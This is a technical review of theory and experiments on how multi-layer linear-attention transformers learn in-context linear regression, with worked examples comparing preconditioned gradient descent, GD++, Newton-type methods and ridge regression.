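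The proof again relies on symmetry. Suppose that changing one of the matrices in a stack from this set lowers the loss at a certain rate. Averaging that change over suitable rotations gives a change that stays in the set and lowers the loss equally fast. Training restricted to the set therefore keeps lowering the loss as long as the full gradient isn't small. If the gradient stayed above some positive size throughout the set, the loss would eventually fall below zero, which is impossible for an average squared error.

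A point with zero gradient is called a critical point. It can be a minimum, but it can also be a saddle, from which some direction still leads downwards. The two-example prompts are simple enough to show a saddle in the set of Theorem 3. Take n = d = 2 and Σ = I, and let the two layers have scalar steps a_0 and a_1. With s = a_0 + a_1 and p = a_0a_1, the average squared error is

2 − 4s + 5s² + 10p − 36sp + 83p².

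The best pair of equal steps is about 0.32 in each layer, with an error of 1.02. The full gradient is zero there, because the layers are interchangeable and so are the directions. But steps of 0.65 and 0.19, in either order, give an error of 0.93. The short step removes error along eigenvectors of Σ̂ with unusually large eigenvalues, around 5.4, so the other step can be longer. A stack can therefore satisfy the conclusion of Theorem 3 without having the lowest error among stacks of its kind, and Ahn and colleagues prove that the loss can have several critical points. Their theorem also doesn't establish that training ends near the set.

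An experiment tested this last point on prompts with n = 20 examples in d = 5 dimensions. The eigenvalues of Σ were 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, as in the table above, and a random rotation set its eigenvectors. The three matrices A_0, A_1 and A_2 had random Gaussian initial values and were trained with Adam on batches of 20,000 prompts, with a new batch every 100 steps. The results are averages over five runs, each with a new rotation.

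To measure how far a matrix M is from a multiple of the identity, they used

Dist(M, I) = min_α ‖M − αI‖/‖M‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For A_ℓ = a_ℓΣ⁻¹, the matrix Σ^(1/2)A_ℓΣ^(1/2) is exactly a_ℓI, so its distance is zero. In training, this distance fell towards zero for all three layers. The distance of A_ℓ itself from a multiple of the identity stayed roughly constant, which rules out plain gradient descent. The loss fell almost to zero.

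This is good evidence for the shape of the preconditioner, especially since the matrices started at random and nothing forced them to be symmetric. The measure ignores overall size, so we can't tell from it whether training found the best a_ℓ. Ahn and colleagues take the low loss as a sign of a global minimum, which is plausible, but they have no value for the lowest possible loss of a three-layer stack, which is not exactly zero. The experiment also used a single set of eigenvalues and kept the restriction on the weights.

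### Looped stacks

In a looped stack all the layers share one matrix A, which makes stronger results possible. Gatmiry and colleagues use the same distributions as in Theorem 3 and again fix most of the weights, leaving free only A and a vector u in the last row of P. The vector lets each layer add u·x_i to the residual of example i. They prove that u = 0 at the minimum, so the best looped stack performs exactly L steps of preconditioned gradient descent.

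With u = 0, they write the average loss as

E tr(I − A^(1/2)Σ̂A^(1/2))^(2L).

Each loop multiplies the error by I − AΣ̂, and squaring the error after L loops gives the power 2L. If Σ̂ always equaled Σ, setting A = Σ⁻¹ would make the loss zero. The actual loss measures how far A^(1/2)Σ̂A^(1/2) is from the identity on random prompts.

This formula equals the average squared error only when A is a multiple of Σ⁻¹, and for other A it can be too small. For one loop with n = d = 2, Σ = I and A = diag(1, 0), the average error is 2.5 and the formula gives 2. When Σ = I, the average error is the expected sum of squared entries of B = (I − Σ̂A)ᴸ, while the formula is the expected trace of B². The two are equal if B is symmetric, and otherwise the trace is smaller. The gap disappears as n grows. The minimum is still at A = Σ⁻¹, because the true error is never below the formula and equals it there. However,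 the results on training describe the true loss exactly only if A starts as a multiple of the identity.

**The minimum.** Theorem 3.2 of Gatmiry and colleagues places the best A close to Σ⁻¹. More exactly, all eigenvalues of Σ^(1/2)AΣ^(1/2) lie between 1 − c and 1 + c, where

c = 8(8Ld²/√n)^(1/(2L)).

This c goes to zero extremely slowly as n grows. The theorem requires 8Ld²/√n ≤ 2^(−2L), which means more than 600 million examples per prompt for two loops (L = 2) in ten dimensions (d = 10). The lower limit 1 − c becomes positive only above about 40 trillion examples, so the result is best read as describing the limit of very long prompts.

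Training worked much better than these numbers suggest. In five dimensions, A came very close to the identity even with fewer examples than dimensions. For very short prompts, A can only be close to a multiple of the identity. With n = d = 2, a two-loop stack with A = I has an average error of 35, while the best multiple, the 0.32 found above, has an error of 1.02. As with a single layer, the best step for a short prompt is shorter than the one Σ⁻¹ would give.

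**Training.** The loss is not convex in A, so gradient flow could in principle stop far from the minimum. Gatmiry and colleagues exclude this for Σ = I and u = 0 by proving a property called gradient dominance:

‖∇Loss(A)‖² ≥ (1/16) Loss(A)^((2L−1)/L),

whenever the loss is at least 16Ld4ᴸ/√n. Under this condition the gradient can't vanish where the loss is still high, so any critical point must have a loss below the threshold.

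The exponent comes from a one-dimensional version of the problem. If Σ̂ were exactly 1, the loss would be (1 − a)^(2L) and its derivative would have size 2L|1 − a|^(2L−1). The square of the derivative is therefore proportional to the loss raised to the power (2L − 1)/L. For L = 1, this exponent is 1 and the loss falls exponentially. With more loops, the exponent approaches 2, so the gradient becomes very small near the minimum and training slows down. The time needed to reduce the loss to ξ grows like (1/ξ)^((L−1)/L). In the experiments, A approached the identity more slowly with more loops, but it failed to converge with a single loop, even though theory covers that case best.

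Theorem 3.3 uses gradient dominance to prove that gradient flow brings the loss below any ξ that is at least 16^(L+1)Ld/√n, with A ending close to the optimum. The paper describes this as the first such convergence result for a network of more than one layer on this task.

**How low the loss gets.** The lower limit on ξ is a serious weakness. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, point out that the resulting bound shows no benefit from looping. A single layer taking one gradient step already achieves a loss of order d²/n. They quote the looped bound as d^(5/2)L4ᴸ/√n, which is larger for all n, d and L. The version above has different constants and a smaller power of d, but it also exceeds the one-step loss once n is at least d². Both versions of the bound increase with L, although more loops should lower the loss.

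The fault lies in the proof technique, because the looped models that Gatmiry and colleagues trained reached lower losses with more loops. Their proof bounds the moments of Σ̂ by a counting argument that becomes loose for high powers. Huang and colleagues, whose main subject is a transformer that writes out intermediate weight vectors, replace this with an estimate based on how rarely Σ̂ is far from I. Again for Σ = I, and starting from an A of bounded size, they prove that gradient flow reaches any loss ξ above the order of

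(L²d log²d/n)ᴸ

in a time of order (1/L²)(d/ξ)^((L−1)/L). This requires n to be at least of order dL² log²d.

The proof tracks the eigenvalue of A furthest from 1. As long as its distance from 1 is larger than about √(L²d log²d/n), the random variation in Σ̂ is too small to stop the eigenvalue from moving towards 1. Below that distance the estimate fails, which sets the limit on ξ. The proof's limit is d times the theorem's, but when L is of order log d, a larger constant in front of log d absorbs the difference.

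This theorem shows that loops help, since the quantity in brackets is below 1 for large enough n and the bound now falls exponentially with L. About log d loops are enough to make the loss smaller than any chosen power of 1/d, because the initial squared error is of order d and each loop removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error. When n is d times some power of log d, the loss after a single step is still almost of order d. The theorem uses the formula for the loss from Gatmiry and colleagues, so it has the same restriction on A, and it covers only one matrix, with the other weights fixed.

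If a looped stack has learned an iterative method, running it for more loops should improve its answer. Gatmiry and colleagues trained models with two and with five loops on ten-dimensional inputs with Σ = I, then evaluated them with more loops. The loss kept falling well past the number of loops used in training. It also fell on prompts with a covariance not used in training, though it was higher on those prompts.

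A theorem explains the second finding. When A is close to Σ⁻¹, the error on a prompt with covariance Σ_out shrinks at every loop as long as Σ_out lies between ζΣ and (2 − ζ)Σ for some ζ between 0 and 1. Each loop then multiplies the error by at most about 1 − ζ. With Σ = I, the worked prompt's eigenvalues of 1.31 and 0.19 allow ζ = 0.19, and the slower component of its error was indeed multiplied by 0.81 at each layer. The upper limit on Σ_out is the usual step-size condition, since the iteration diverges when the inputs have more than twice the expected variance in some direction.

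That condition also limits how far extra loops can reduce the average error. Gaussian inputs occasionally produce a prompt whose Σ̂ has an eigenvalue above the limit. Each extra loop increases the error on such a prompt, so the average over all prompts must eventually rise. With many more examples than dimensions, these prompts are so rare that a test is unlikely to include one. Still, the experiment is hard to explain if the stack had merely fitted a polynomial to the two or five loops it was trained on. An untied stack doesn't allow the same test because there is no obvious layer to add after the last.

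Gatmiry and colleagues also compared looped and untied stacks of the same depth and found roughly the same loss for both. In the two-example calculation above, untied steps had a modest advantage, 0.93 against 1.02.

### Untied stacks with all weights free

There is much less theory for the stacks that people usually train, which have separate weights in each layer and no fixed entries. In 2024, Gatmiry and colleagues listed the convergence of training without weight sharing as an open problem. In March 2025, Huang and colleagues counted only two earlier papers on the optimisation of multi-layer transformers for in-context linear regression, one by Ahn and colleagues and one by Gatmiry and colleagues, and added that Ahn and colleagues don't prove that any gradient-based algorithm reaches the solutions they describe. By that account, nobody had then proved that training a stack of two or more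 layers with untied weights leads to successive gradient steps, even when the weights are restricted so that the layers can do nothing else.

The form of the best stack is uncertain when all weights are free. Theorem 1 shows that a single layer gains nothing from its other weights, but this doesn't extend to deeper stacks. The upper rows of P change only the input part of each token, which doesn't affect a single layer's prediction, but in a deeper stack the next layer uses those changed inputs. The multi-layer theorems above all set the upper rows to zero. When von Oswald and colleagues trained stacks without that restriction, both a two-layer looped stack and a five-layer untied one predicted better than the same number of plain gradient steps with tuned step sizes.

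## Changing the inputs between steps: why trained stacks beat plain gradient descent

When the upper rows of P_ℓ are trainable, the trained stack uses them to change the inputs between layers. Von Oswald and colleagues found that their stacks shrink the inputs along the directions in which the examples vary most, which makes the next layer's regression problem easier. They named this algorithm GD++.

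### The input map and its effect on the eigenvalues

Let X be the d × n matrix whose columns are the example inputs. Its Gram matrix, XXᵀ = Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ, is n times the prompt covariance Σ̂. A gradient step of size β per example therefore multiplies the error along an eigenvector of XXᵀ by 1 − βλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. A GD++ layer takes this step and at the same time replaces every input x_j, including the query's, by

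(I − γXXᵀ)x_j = x_j − γ Σ_i x_i (x_i·x_j),

where γ is a small positive number. The sum uses the same scores x_i·x_j as the gradient step, so one attention head can do both. The key and query matrices stay as they were, and the others become

W_V = [I, 0; 0, −1],  P = [−γI, 0; 0, η/n].

The new inputs are (I − γXXᵀ)X, and their Gram matrix is (I − γXXᵀ)XXᵀ(I − γXXᵀ). It has the same eigenvectors as XXᵀ, and each eigenvalue λ becomes

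λ(1 − γλ)².

This function hardly changes small eigenvalues. It rises to a maximum of 4/(27γ) at λ = 1/(3γ), falls to zero at λ = 1/γ, and exceeds λ when λ is greater than 2/γ. For example, with γ = 0.2, every eigenvalue between 0.4 and 3.4 ends up between 0.33 and 0.75, so a condition number of up to 8.5 falls to at most 2.2. If γ is too large, an eigenvalue near 1/γ becomes almost zero, and later layers can then do little to reduce the error in that direction.

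The label slots still hold the residuals of a linear model in the original inputs. If the first ℓ layers have together multiplied the inputs by a matrix M_ℓ, the next step changes the model to

w_(ℓ+1) = w_ℓ + β M_ℓ² Σ_i (y_i − w_ℓ·x_i) x_i.

This is a preconditioned gradient step on the original squared error R, with preconditioner ηM_ℓ². The preconditioners in the previous section are stored in the weights and are the same for every prompt, but M_ℓ is computed from the current prompt's inputs. The GD++ preconditioner can therefore move towards Σ̂⁻¹, which the weights can't store because it changes with the prompt.

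The input map also raises the degree of the computation. Along one eigenvector, layer ℓ multiplies the error by 1 − β_ℓλ_ℓ, where λ_0 = λ and λ_(ℓ+1) = λ_ℓ(1 − γ_ℓλ_ℓ)². Each map triples the degree, so λ_ℓ is a polynomial of degree 3^ℓ in λ. The product of the factors from L layers has degree

1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^(L−1) = (3^L − 1)/2,

whereas L plain gradient steps give degree L. That is 13 against 3 for three layers, and 121 against 5 for five. In terms of the numbers in the prompt, the prediction now has degree 3^L, the highest that any stack of L linear-attention layers can reach.

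A high degree does not guarantee a small error, because the polynomial has to stay near zero over the whole range of the prompts' eigenvalues, and GD++ has only two adjustable numbers per layer to shape it.

### Three layers on the worked prompt

For the prompt with x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (1, 1), the Gram matrix is [2, 1; 1, 1], with eigenvalues 2.618 and 0.382 and condition number 6.85. If the first layer takes the same step as before, β = 0.5, and also maps the inputs with γ = 0.2, then x_1, x_2 and x_q become (0.6, −0.2), (0.4, 0.6) and (1, 0.4), and the condition number falls to 1.82.

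The second layer can now take a step of β = 2. This multiplies the error in the direction of the large eigenvalue by −0.19, whereas the same step on the original inputs would have multiplied it by −4.24. The second layer also maps the inputs, with γ = 0.7, and the third layer takes a step of β = 5.

| Layer | β | Eigenvalues at this layer | Factors on the error | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
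| 1 | 0.5 | 2.618 and 0.382 | −0.309 and 0.809 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.594 and 0.326 | −0.188 and 0.348 | 2.84 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.203 and 0.194 | −0.014 and 0.029 | 3.003 |

The correct answer is 3, and three plain steps of β = 0.5 give 3.125. This comparison favours GD++ because these values of β and γ suit this prompt. Two plain steps with sizes chosen for the prompt would reach w⋆ exactly.

A fairer test is to keep the weights and change the prompt. When the second example becomes x_2 = (0, 1) with y_2 = 1, both eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are 1 and the correct prediction is still 3. The same three GD++ layers predict 3.01, and three plain gradient descent steps with β = 0.5 predict 2.625. The two plain steps that gave the exact answer on the first prompt now predict 6.

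### Two looped layers and five untied layers

Von Oswald and colleagues trained deeper stacks on the same task as their single layer and compared them with both algorithms. For a looped stack of two layers, they tuned one step size for plain gradient descent, and one step size and one γ for GD++. For an untied stack of five layers, they tuned a separate step size and γ for each layer, which makes ten numbers. (The last γ has no effect on the prediction, so only nine of them matter.)

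Early in training, the implicit linear models of both stacks were close to those that plain gradient descent produces. As training continued, the stacks moved away from plain gradient descent and closer to GD++. By the end, both matched GD++ almost perfectly and had a lower loss than plain gradient descent, and the five-layer stack's loss was close to zero.

The γ values that training found also fit the explanation in terms of eigenvalues. In two-layer looped stacks trained on prompts with 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples, γ was 0.179, 0.099, 0.056 and 0.029. The largest eigenvalues of XXᵀ over 10,000 prompts were 4.6, 7.7, 10.8 and 17.2, which puts γλ between 0.82 and 0.50. These eigenvalues are all below 1/γ, where the map would erase a direction, but well above 1/(3γ), where its output is largest. (The eigenvalues are too small for inputs drawn between −1 and 1, as the paper describes them.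 With 100 such examples, the average eigenvalue would be 33. Inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 would fit.)

The stacks were then tested outside the training range, with the inputs or w⋆ rescaled, or with inputs drawn from normal, exponential or Laplace distributions instead of the uniform one. The looped stack behaved almost exactly like GD++. The five-layer stack also followed GD++ near the training range, but less closely far from it. To keep training stable at this depth, token values were clipped to between −10 and 10 after each layer, in both the trained stack and the tuned algorithm. The clipping makes both losses level off for large inputs, so agreement there is weaker evidence than agreement near the training range.

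Averaging the trained weights with those of GD++ worked for the looped stack, after the same rescaling as for a single layer. Averaging raised the loss for the five untied layers, except with some random seeds, and the paper leaves finding a better correction to later work.

This failure has at least two possible explanations. The trained stack may run GD++ with a different schedule of steps. Even plain gradient descent can fail the averaging test for this reason. On the worked prompt, steps of 1 and 0.5 predict 3.375 in either order, but averaging the two stacks gives two steps of 0.75, which predict 3.047. Or the trained stack may perform some other computation whose final output resembles that of GD++ on typical prompts, which could explain why the two diverge far from the training range. The alignment measures can't distinguish these explanations because they compare only the final linear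 models. Comparing the tokens after every layer would be more informative.

Giving each layer its own weights improves predictions, regardless of how the five layers compute them. A looped stack of ten layers matched looped GD++ and passed the averaging test, but it predicted less accurately than the five layers with separate weights. Every layer in a looped stack must use the same β and γ, even though the eigenvalues shrink from layer to layer.

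### A layer that takes no step

All these stacks receive each input and its label in one token. When inputs and labels were in separate tokens, the two-layer network of von Oswald and colleagues matched only one step of gradient descent, apparently because it used its first layer to copy labels.

They also constructed weights for this copying. Each token has a position vector. The first layer compares only these vectors, so that each input token attends to the token after it, which holds its label. The layer then overwrites the input token's position vector with the label. The second layer receives joint tokens and can take an ordinary gradient step.

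The timing of changes during training is indirect evidence of copying. The first layer's sensitivity to the next token rose shortly before the loss fell, while its sensitivity to the other tokens stayed low. Training took about ten times as long as with joint tokens, and its speed varied a lot between random seeds. Even without the evidence of copying, the loss shows that two layers need not perform two gradient steps. For prompts in this format, a stack that uses its first layer for copying has at most L − 1 layers left for gradient steps.

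### Input maps when the covariance is not the identity

The experiments by von Oswald and colleagues used inputs that vary equally in all directions. Theorem 4 of Ahn and colleagues covers inputs with any invertible covariance Σ, where w⋆ again has covariance Σ⁻¹. In this theorem, the upper-left block of P_ℓ is also free. This block is a d × d matrix B_ℓ that controls how the layer changes the inputs. The theorem considers stacks with A_ℓ = a_ℓΣ⁻¹ and B_ℓ = b_ℓI, where a_ℓ and b_ℓ can be any numbers. For some of these stacks, the gradient of the loss with respect to all the A_ℓ and B_ℓ is arbitrarily close to zero.

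For Σ = I, these stacks perform GD++. For any other Σ, they perform GD++ on the inputs multiplied by Σ^(−1/2), which have covariance I. The fixed matrix Σ⁻¹ thus corrects for the covariance that all prompts share, and the input map corrects for each prompt's deviation from it.

As with Ahn and colleagues' earlier theorem for fixed inputs, these points need not be minima, and the stack still can't mix labels into inputs. They therefore tested whether training leads to these points. They used three layers, n = 10 examples and d = 5 dimensions, with the same eigenvalues of Σ as in their previous experiment, and trained A_0, A_1, A_2, B_0 and B_1 without forcing any to be symmetric. The matrices B_0 and B_1 approached multiples of the identity, A_0, A_1 and A_2 approached multiples of Σ⁻¹, and the loss approached zero.

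The norm of A_ℓ grew from layer to layer, so the stack took short steps first and long steps last. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to the better conditioning of the later inputs, which makes long steps safe. The inputs also become smaller, so steps must be longer to have the same effect. Both reasons apply in the worked example, where β rises from 0.5 to 5 while the largest eigenvalue falls from 2.6 to 0.2. When Ahn and colleagues kept the inputs fixed, the norm grew less.

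### Are the layers closer to Newton's method?

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue against gradient descent as the explanation. They compare transformers with iterative Newton, a method that improves an estimate N_k of the inverse of XXᵀ:

N_(k+1) = 2N_k − N_k XXᵀ N_k.

After k iterations of iterative Newton, the regression weights are N_k Σ_i y_i x_i. Each iteration roughly doubles the highest power of XXᵀ in this expression, whereas each plain gradient step adds one. Iterative Newton takes on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε) iterations to reach an error ε, while gradient descent takes on the order of κ log(1/ε).

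Their network was a 12-layer GPT-2 model with eight heads per layer, softmax attention and a causal mask, so it was not a linear-attention stack. They trained it on noiseless prompts of up to 40 examples in 20 dimensions. To get a prediction from every layer, they froze the network and trained a new linear readout for each one. They then looked for the number of Newton iterations, or of gradient steps, that gave errors most similar to each layer's.

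From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer added the equivalent of about three Newton iterations, and the last layers roughly computed the least-squares solution. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match a layer's output grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

In a harder test, half the eigenvalues of Σ were 100 and half were 1 (κ = 100), and each prompt had new random eigenvectors, so no fixed preconditioner could suit every prompt. The final predictions matched 21 Newton iterations, as they had for Σ = I, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. This network therefore can't be taking one gradient step per layer, either plain or with a fixed preconditioner.

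The evidence for Newton's method itself is weaker. BFGS, another fast method that builds up curvature information as it runs, also matched the layers at a steady rate, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They also construct a transformer that performs k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers, using full attention and ReLU in place of softmax. With twelve layers, it would complete four iterations, far fewer than the 21 that the trained network matched, so the trained network can't be using this construction.

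GD++ is also a second-order method. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) prove in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* that it can reach an error ε in a number of layers of order log κ + log log(1/ε), where κ is the condition number. Iterative Newton needs the same order of steps. They set γ = 1/(3λ_max) in each layer, which shrinks the largest eigenvalue to 4/9 of its size and hardly changes the small ones, so a large κ falls by a factor of about 2.25 per layer. Once κ is 1 + δ for a small δ, the next layer reduces it to about 1 + 0.75δ².

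Eight successive maps reduce the condition number from κ = 100 to about 44.7, 20.2, 9.3, 4.4, 2.3, 1.40, 1.07 and 1.003. A gradient step in the ninth layer can then remove all but 0.2 per cent of the error. Nine plain steps of length 1/λ_max would leave 91 per cent of the error in the slowest direction. The layers can't share weights under this schedule, because γ has to grow by a factor of 9/4 per layer, and the largest eigenvalue must be known in advance.

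Fu and colleagues noted in a later version of their paper that this result supports their claim. GD++ and Newton's method therefore converge at similar speeds, though the match is only approximate. The polynomial degree of GD++ triples with each layer, while that of iterative Newton doubles with each iteration, so by this crude count one GD++ layer equals about 1.6 Newton iterations. A layer of the GPT-2 model equaled about three, but the limit on polynomial degree doesn't apply to that model because it has softmax and feedforward blocks.

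The proof uses only the gradient step in the last layer, and all earlier layers just prepare the inputs. A GD++ layer does take a gradient step, but most of the gain over plain gradient descent comes from the input map.

### Prompts with different amounts of noise

Vladymyrov and colleagues also studied what a stack does when GD++ is no longer enough. For each prompt, they drew σ uniformly between 0 and some maximum, then added noise with that standard deviation to the labels. When σ is known, ridge regression gives the best prediction by shrinking the least-squares answer more when there is more noise, but the stack has to infer σ from the prompt.

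They compared stacks with all weights free, stacks with diagonal weight matrices, and stacks restricted to GD++. The diagonal version shows what else a layer can do. Since all input coordinates have the same distribution, each layer reduces to four numbers:

x_j ← x_j + ω_xx Σ_i x_i (x_i·x_j) + ω_xy y_j Σ_i y_i x_i,

y_j ← y_j + ω_yx Σ_i y_i (x_i·x_j) + ω_yy y_j Σ_i y_i².

Here x_j and y_j are the current contents of the token. GD++ uses only ω_xx, for the input map, and ω_yx, for the gradient step.

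The number ω_yy multiplies all label slots, including the query's, by 1 + ω_yy Σ_i y_i². After a gradient step has removed most of the signal, this sum mainly measures the noise, so a negative ω_yy shrinks the prediction more for noisier prompts. The number ω_xy mixes labels into the inputs. In a simplified two-layer calculation, this shortens the next gradient step when the least-squares fit leaves large residuals.

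The experiments used stacks of one to seven layers, trained on prompts with n = 20 and d = 10. The table gives some of the results, measured by how far the loss exceeds that of ridge regression with known σ.

| Largest σ | Layers | GD++ | Diagonal weights | All weights free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.341 | 0.265 | 0.264 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.00010 | 0.00012 | 0.00016 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.366 | 0.242 | 0.245 |
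| 5 | 7 | 0.344 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

Without noise, the extra freedom lowered the loss noticeably at two layers but made little difference in deeper stacks. With four layers, the free stack did slightly worse than GD++. GD++ is a special case of the free stack, so training can't have found the free stack's best weights. These results support GD++ as a description of deeper stacks on noiseless prompts, although two stacks can reach the same loss through different computations.

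The description fails when the noise level varies between prompts. Seven layers of GD++ did about as well as ridge regression with one fixed noise estimate for all prompts, which had an excess loss of 0.365. The free and diagonal stacks matched a tuned form of ridge regression that estimates the noise in each prompt, with an excess loss of 0.049.

"One gradient step per layer" is therefore too narrow a description, because a layer can also rescale the predictions or adjust the length of a later step. With only two possible noise levels and very many examples, Vladymyrov and colleagues construct a two-layer stack that reaches the optimal ridge solution. The first layer takes a gradient step and the second only rescales.

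They also prove that every linear-attention stack with this kind of prompt maintains an implicit linear model. After any layer, whatever the weights, the query's label slot holds −w·x_q for some vector w that depends on the examples. Finding such a vector in a trained stack is therefore not evidence of gradient descent, and any evidence has to come from how w changes between layers. With diagonal weights, the change contains a gradient-like term and a second vector that accumulates such terms from earlier layers. This resembles momentum, in which each step partly continues the previous ones, except that matrices that depend on the prompt replace the usual constants.

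### The same predictions from a different computation

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) made the layer-by-layer comparison missing from the five-layer experiment, but on a related task. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, they trained linear-attention stacks to fill in the hidden block D of a low-rank matrix [A, C; B, D]. Linear regression is the special case in which A holds the example inputs, B their labels, C the query input and D its unknown label. In the experiments, A was 18 × 18, D was 2 × 2, and the matrix had rank 10 and a condition number of about 1,000. Half the training matrices contained a little noise.

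After training, one head per layer was enough, and the weight products were almost diagonal. The authors simplified them to an update rule that they call EAGLE. With symbols that match those of GD++, it is

A ← A − γAAᵀA,  B ← B − γBAᵀA,

C ← C − βAAᵀC,  D ← D − βBAᵀC.

The rule reproduced the contents of the stack after each of the first four layers, with an average squared difference per entry below 6 × 10⁻⁴. The same rule appeared when several attention heads could each see only their own part of the data. It also appeared, with a random projection added, when the attention matrices were limited in rank to about a quarter of the number of columns.

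Lutz and colleagues describe EAGLE's update as the same as GD++'s when D is a single number. The predictions agree at every layer, because both algorithms multiply the error along an eigenvector by 1 − β_ℓλ_ℓ and change the eigenvalues in the same way. But the intermediate tokens differ, because GD++ updates the labels B with β and the query input C with γ, while EAGLE uses γ for B and β for C.

GD++ turns the example labels into residuals, whereas EAGLE keeps them as exact labels for the changed inputs and turns the query input into the part that still needs a prediction. On the worked prompt, with γ = 0.2 and β = 0.5 in the first layer, GD++ leaves −0.5 in both label slots. EAGLE leaves labels of 0.4 and 1, which are the dot products of w⋆ with the new inputs, and a query input of (−0.5, −0.5). Both predict 4 after this layer and 2.84 after a second layer with β = 2.

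The difference comes from the layout of the tokens. In the layout Lutz and colleagues use, each token holds one row of the matrix, so the weights can treat the query differently from the examples but can't treat inputs differently from labels. In the layout von Oswald and colleagues use, the weights can distinguish inputs from labels but not the query from the examples. Whether the label slots hold residuals therefore depends partly on how the prompt is arranged, and can't be determined from the predictions alone.

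The trained values were γ ≈ 1/λ_max and β ≈ 1.9/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of AAᵀ typically found in a training batch. The step size β is just below the stability limit of 2/λ_max. A direction with exactly this eigenvalue would keep 90 per cent of its error and then vanish from the inputs, so these values only work well because most prompts have smaller eigenvalues. The paper's proof of second-order convergence uses shorter steps, with γ = 1/(3λ_max) and β = 1/λ_max, so it does not directly cover the trained stack.

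Lutz and colleagues reject the gradient-descent reading for two reasons. First, gradient descent searches for a parameter, while training gives the network no indication that one exists. This is not a strong objection, since the prediction defines a weight vector w regardless, and we can examine how each layer changes it. Second, the algorithm looks more like a Newton-type procedure for conditioning A, wrapped around a direct prediction. That fits the proof by Vladymyrov and colleagues, in which a single gradient step follows many rounds of conditioning. But conditioning A alone would leave D at zero. A layer adds to the prediction only through the term βBAᵀC, which has the form of a gradient step from zero on the current A and B.

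## How much each added layer helps

The benefit of another layer depends on how the input covariance varies between prompts. If all prompts share one covariance and contain many examples, a single layer can achieve almost all of the reduction in error. If the covariance changes from prompt to prompt, more layers keep lowering the error. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2026), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, study a model simple enough that the loss can be calculated in both cases.

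The model is a looped stack whose layers leave the inputs unchanged, so L layers take exactly L gradient steps, all preconditioned by the same matrix A. As the number of examples n and the dimension d grow together with a fixed ratio α = n/d, random differences between prompts with the same covariance average out, and the loss becomes an explicit formula.

### Inputs that vary equally in all directions

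Suppose first that the inputs and w⋆ both have covariance I. If gradient flow starts from A = 0, then A stays a multiple of the identity, and training only has to choose one step size η. Without label noise, the loss per dimension is

∫ ρ(λ)(1 − ηλ)^(2L) dλ,

where ρ is the density of the eigenvalues of Σ̂. A loss of 1 corresponds to always predicting zero. The even power makes the loss convex in η, so gradient flow reaches the best step.

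In the limit of large d, ρ is the Marchenko–Pastur density. For n ≥ d, the eigenvalues lie between (1 − 1/√α)² and (1 + 1/√α)². For n < d, a fraction 1 − α of the eigenvalues is zero, and no number of steps reduces the error in the corresponding directions.

The best step turns out to be η = α/(1 + α) at every depth. The function λρ(λ) is half an ellipse centred on 1 + 1/α, and the derivative of the loss is proportional to the integral of λρ(λ)(1 − ηλ)^(2L−1). At this η, the odd power takes opposite values on the two sides of the centre, so the integral is zero. (In small dimensions the best step does depend on depth. For two examples in two dimensions, it was 0.4 for one layer and 0.32 for two loops.)

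The same symmetry gives the exact benefit of each layer. Going from ℓ to ℓ + 1 layers lowers the loss by

[α/(1 + α)] · C_ℓ · [α/(1 + α)²]^ℓ,

where C_0, C_1, C_2, … are the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, and so on.

| Layers | n = d/2 | n = d | n = 4d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.593 | 0.375 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.560 | 0.313 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 0.530 | 0.246 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.508 | 0.176 | 0.0003 |
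| Limit | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With four times as many examples as dimensions, each layer removes at least 36 per cent of the remaining loss. With equal numbers of examples and dimensions (n = d), the second layer removes a quarter of it, but the tenth removes only 5 per cent. The loss after L layers falls roughly as 1/√(πL), so halving it takes four times as many layers. In this case, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance Σ̂ extend down to zero, so for any L there are directions in which L steps barely reduce the error.

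The one-layer value of 1/(1 + α) differs from the (1 + α)⁻² that Bordelon and colleagues give in an October 2025 preprint of the paper. For n = d, their value would be 0.25 instead of 0.5. They measure the one-layer loss by the squared distance between A and the identity, which leaves out the random variation of Σ̂ between prompts. At η = 0.5, the distance contributes (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 and the variation another 0.25. The exact one-layer error given earlier for finite n and d also approaches 1/(1 + α) per dimension.

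Label noise adds a second term to the loss, which grows when the stacked layers fit directions with small eigenvalues too closely. For a single layer with noise variance σ², the best step size falls to α/(1 + α + σ²).

### One covariance, or a new one for each prompt

Now let the inputs have some other covariance Σ that is the same for every prompt. With very long prompts, training moves A towards Σ⁻¹, and one step from zero reaches w⋆. Depth helps only when prompts are short enough for Σ̂ to differ noticeably from Σ. If w⋆ has covariance Σ⁻¹, the table above also applies to A = ηΣ⁻¹.

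Although one layer is enough, training its weights can take a long time. Each eigenvalue of A has to grow separately, and it grows slowly along directions where the inputs vary little and Σ⁻¹ is therefore largest.

In the third setting that Bordelon and colleagues study, the covariance has the same eigenvalues in every prompt, but a new random rotation sets its eigenvectors each time. The covariance of w⋆ rotates with it. Because the directions with small eigenvalues change from prompt to prompt, no fixed matrix can lengthen the steps along them. Bordelon and colleagues show that gradient flow from zero again keeps A = ηI, so the stack learns plain gradient descent, with a single step size that has to work for both large and small eigenvalues.

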